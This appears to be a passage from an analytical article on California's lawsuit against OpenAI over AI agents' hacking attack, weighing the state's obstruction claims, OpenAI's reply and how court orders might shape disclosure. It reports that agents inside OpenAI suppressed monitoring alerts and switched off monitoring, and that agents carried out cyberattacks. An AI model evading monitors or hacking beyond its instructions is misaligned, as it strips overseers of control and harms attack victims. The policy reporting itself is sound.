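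The state says it can't tell either. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, it accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. NPR reports that the state also alleges OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, which would give employees a way to report concerns without going through the company.

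OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major developers had found. He told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack, citing technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. No court has ruled on either side's account.

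Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. As Johnson notes, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court order against OpenAI alone would leave those practices in place at other companies. But the fact that other developers have the same problem doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

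#### Candour as evidence

Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. He cites its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. CBS News reports that he also cites nearly a decade of company warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. Those warnings help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

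A lawyer at a rival developer could conclude from this that their own company should publish less, which is the reaction the earlier model predicts when the response becomes harsher. But the state also attacks OpenAI for what it didn't publish, so silence isn't safe either. The lawsuit's effect on other developers will depend partly on whether the court, or any settlement, treats the incidents OpenAI disclosed more leniently than the ones it withheld. Treating them alike would give developers little reason to report future incidents.

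A court order could also supply some of what was missing before July. It could set specific rules for testing dangerous models, require an outsider to check that OpenAI follows them, and give the company a deadline for telling the state about each loss of control. A judge could then punish a breach without deciding what "strict control" meant. But a judgment may take years, and the order would bind only OpenAI.
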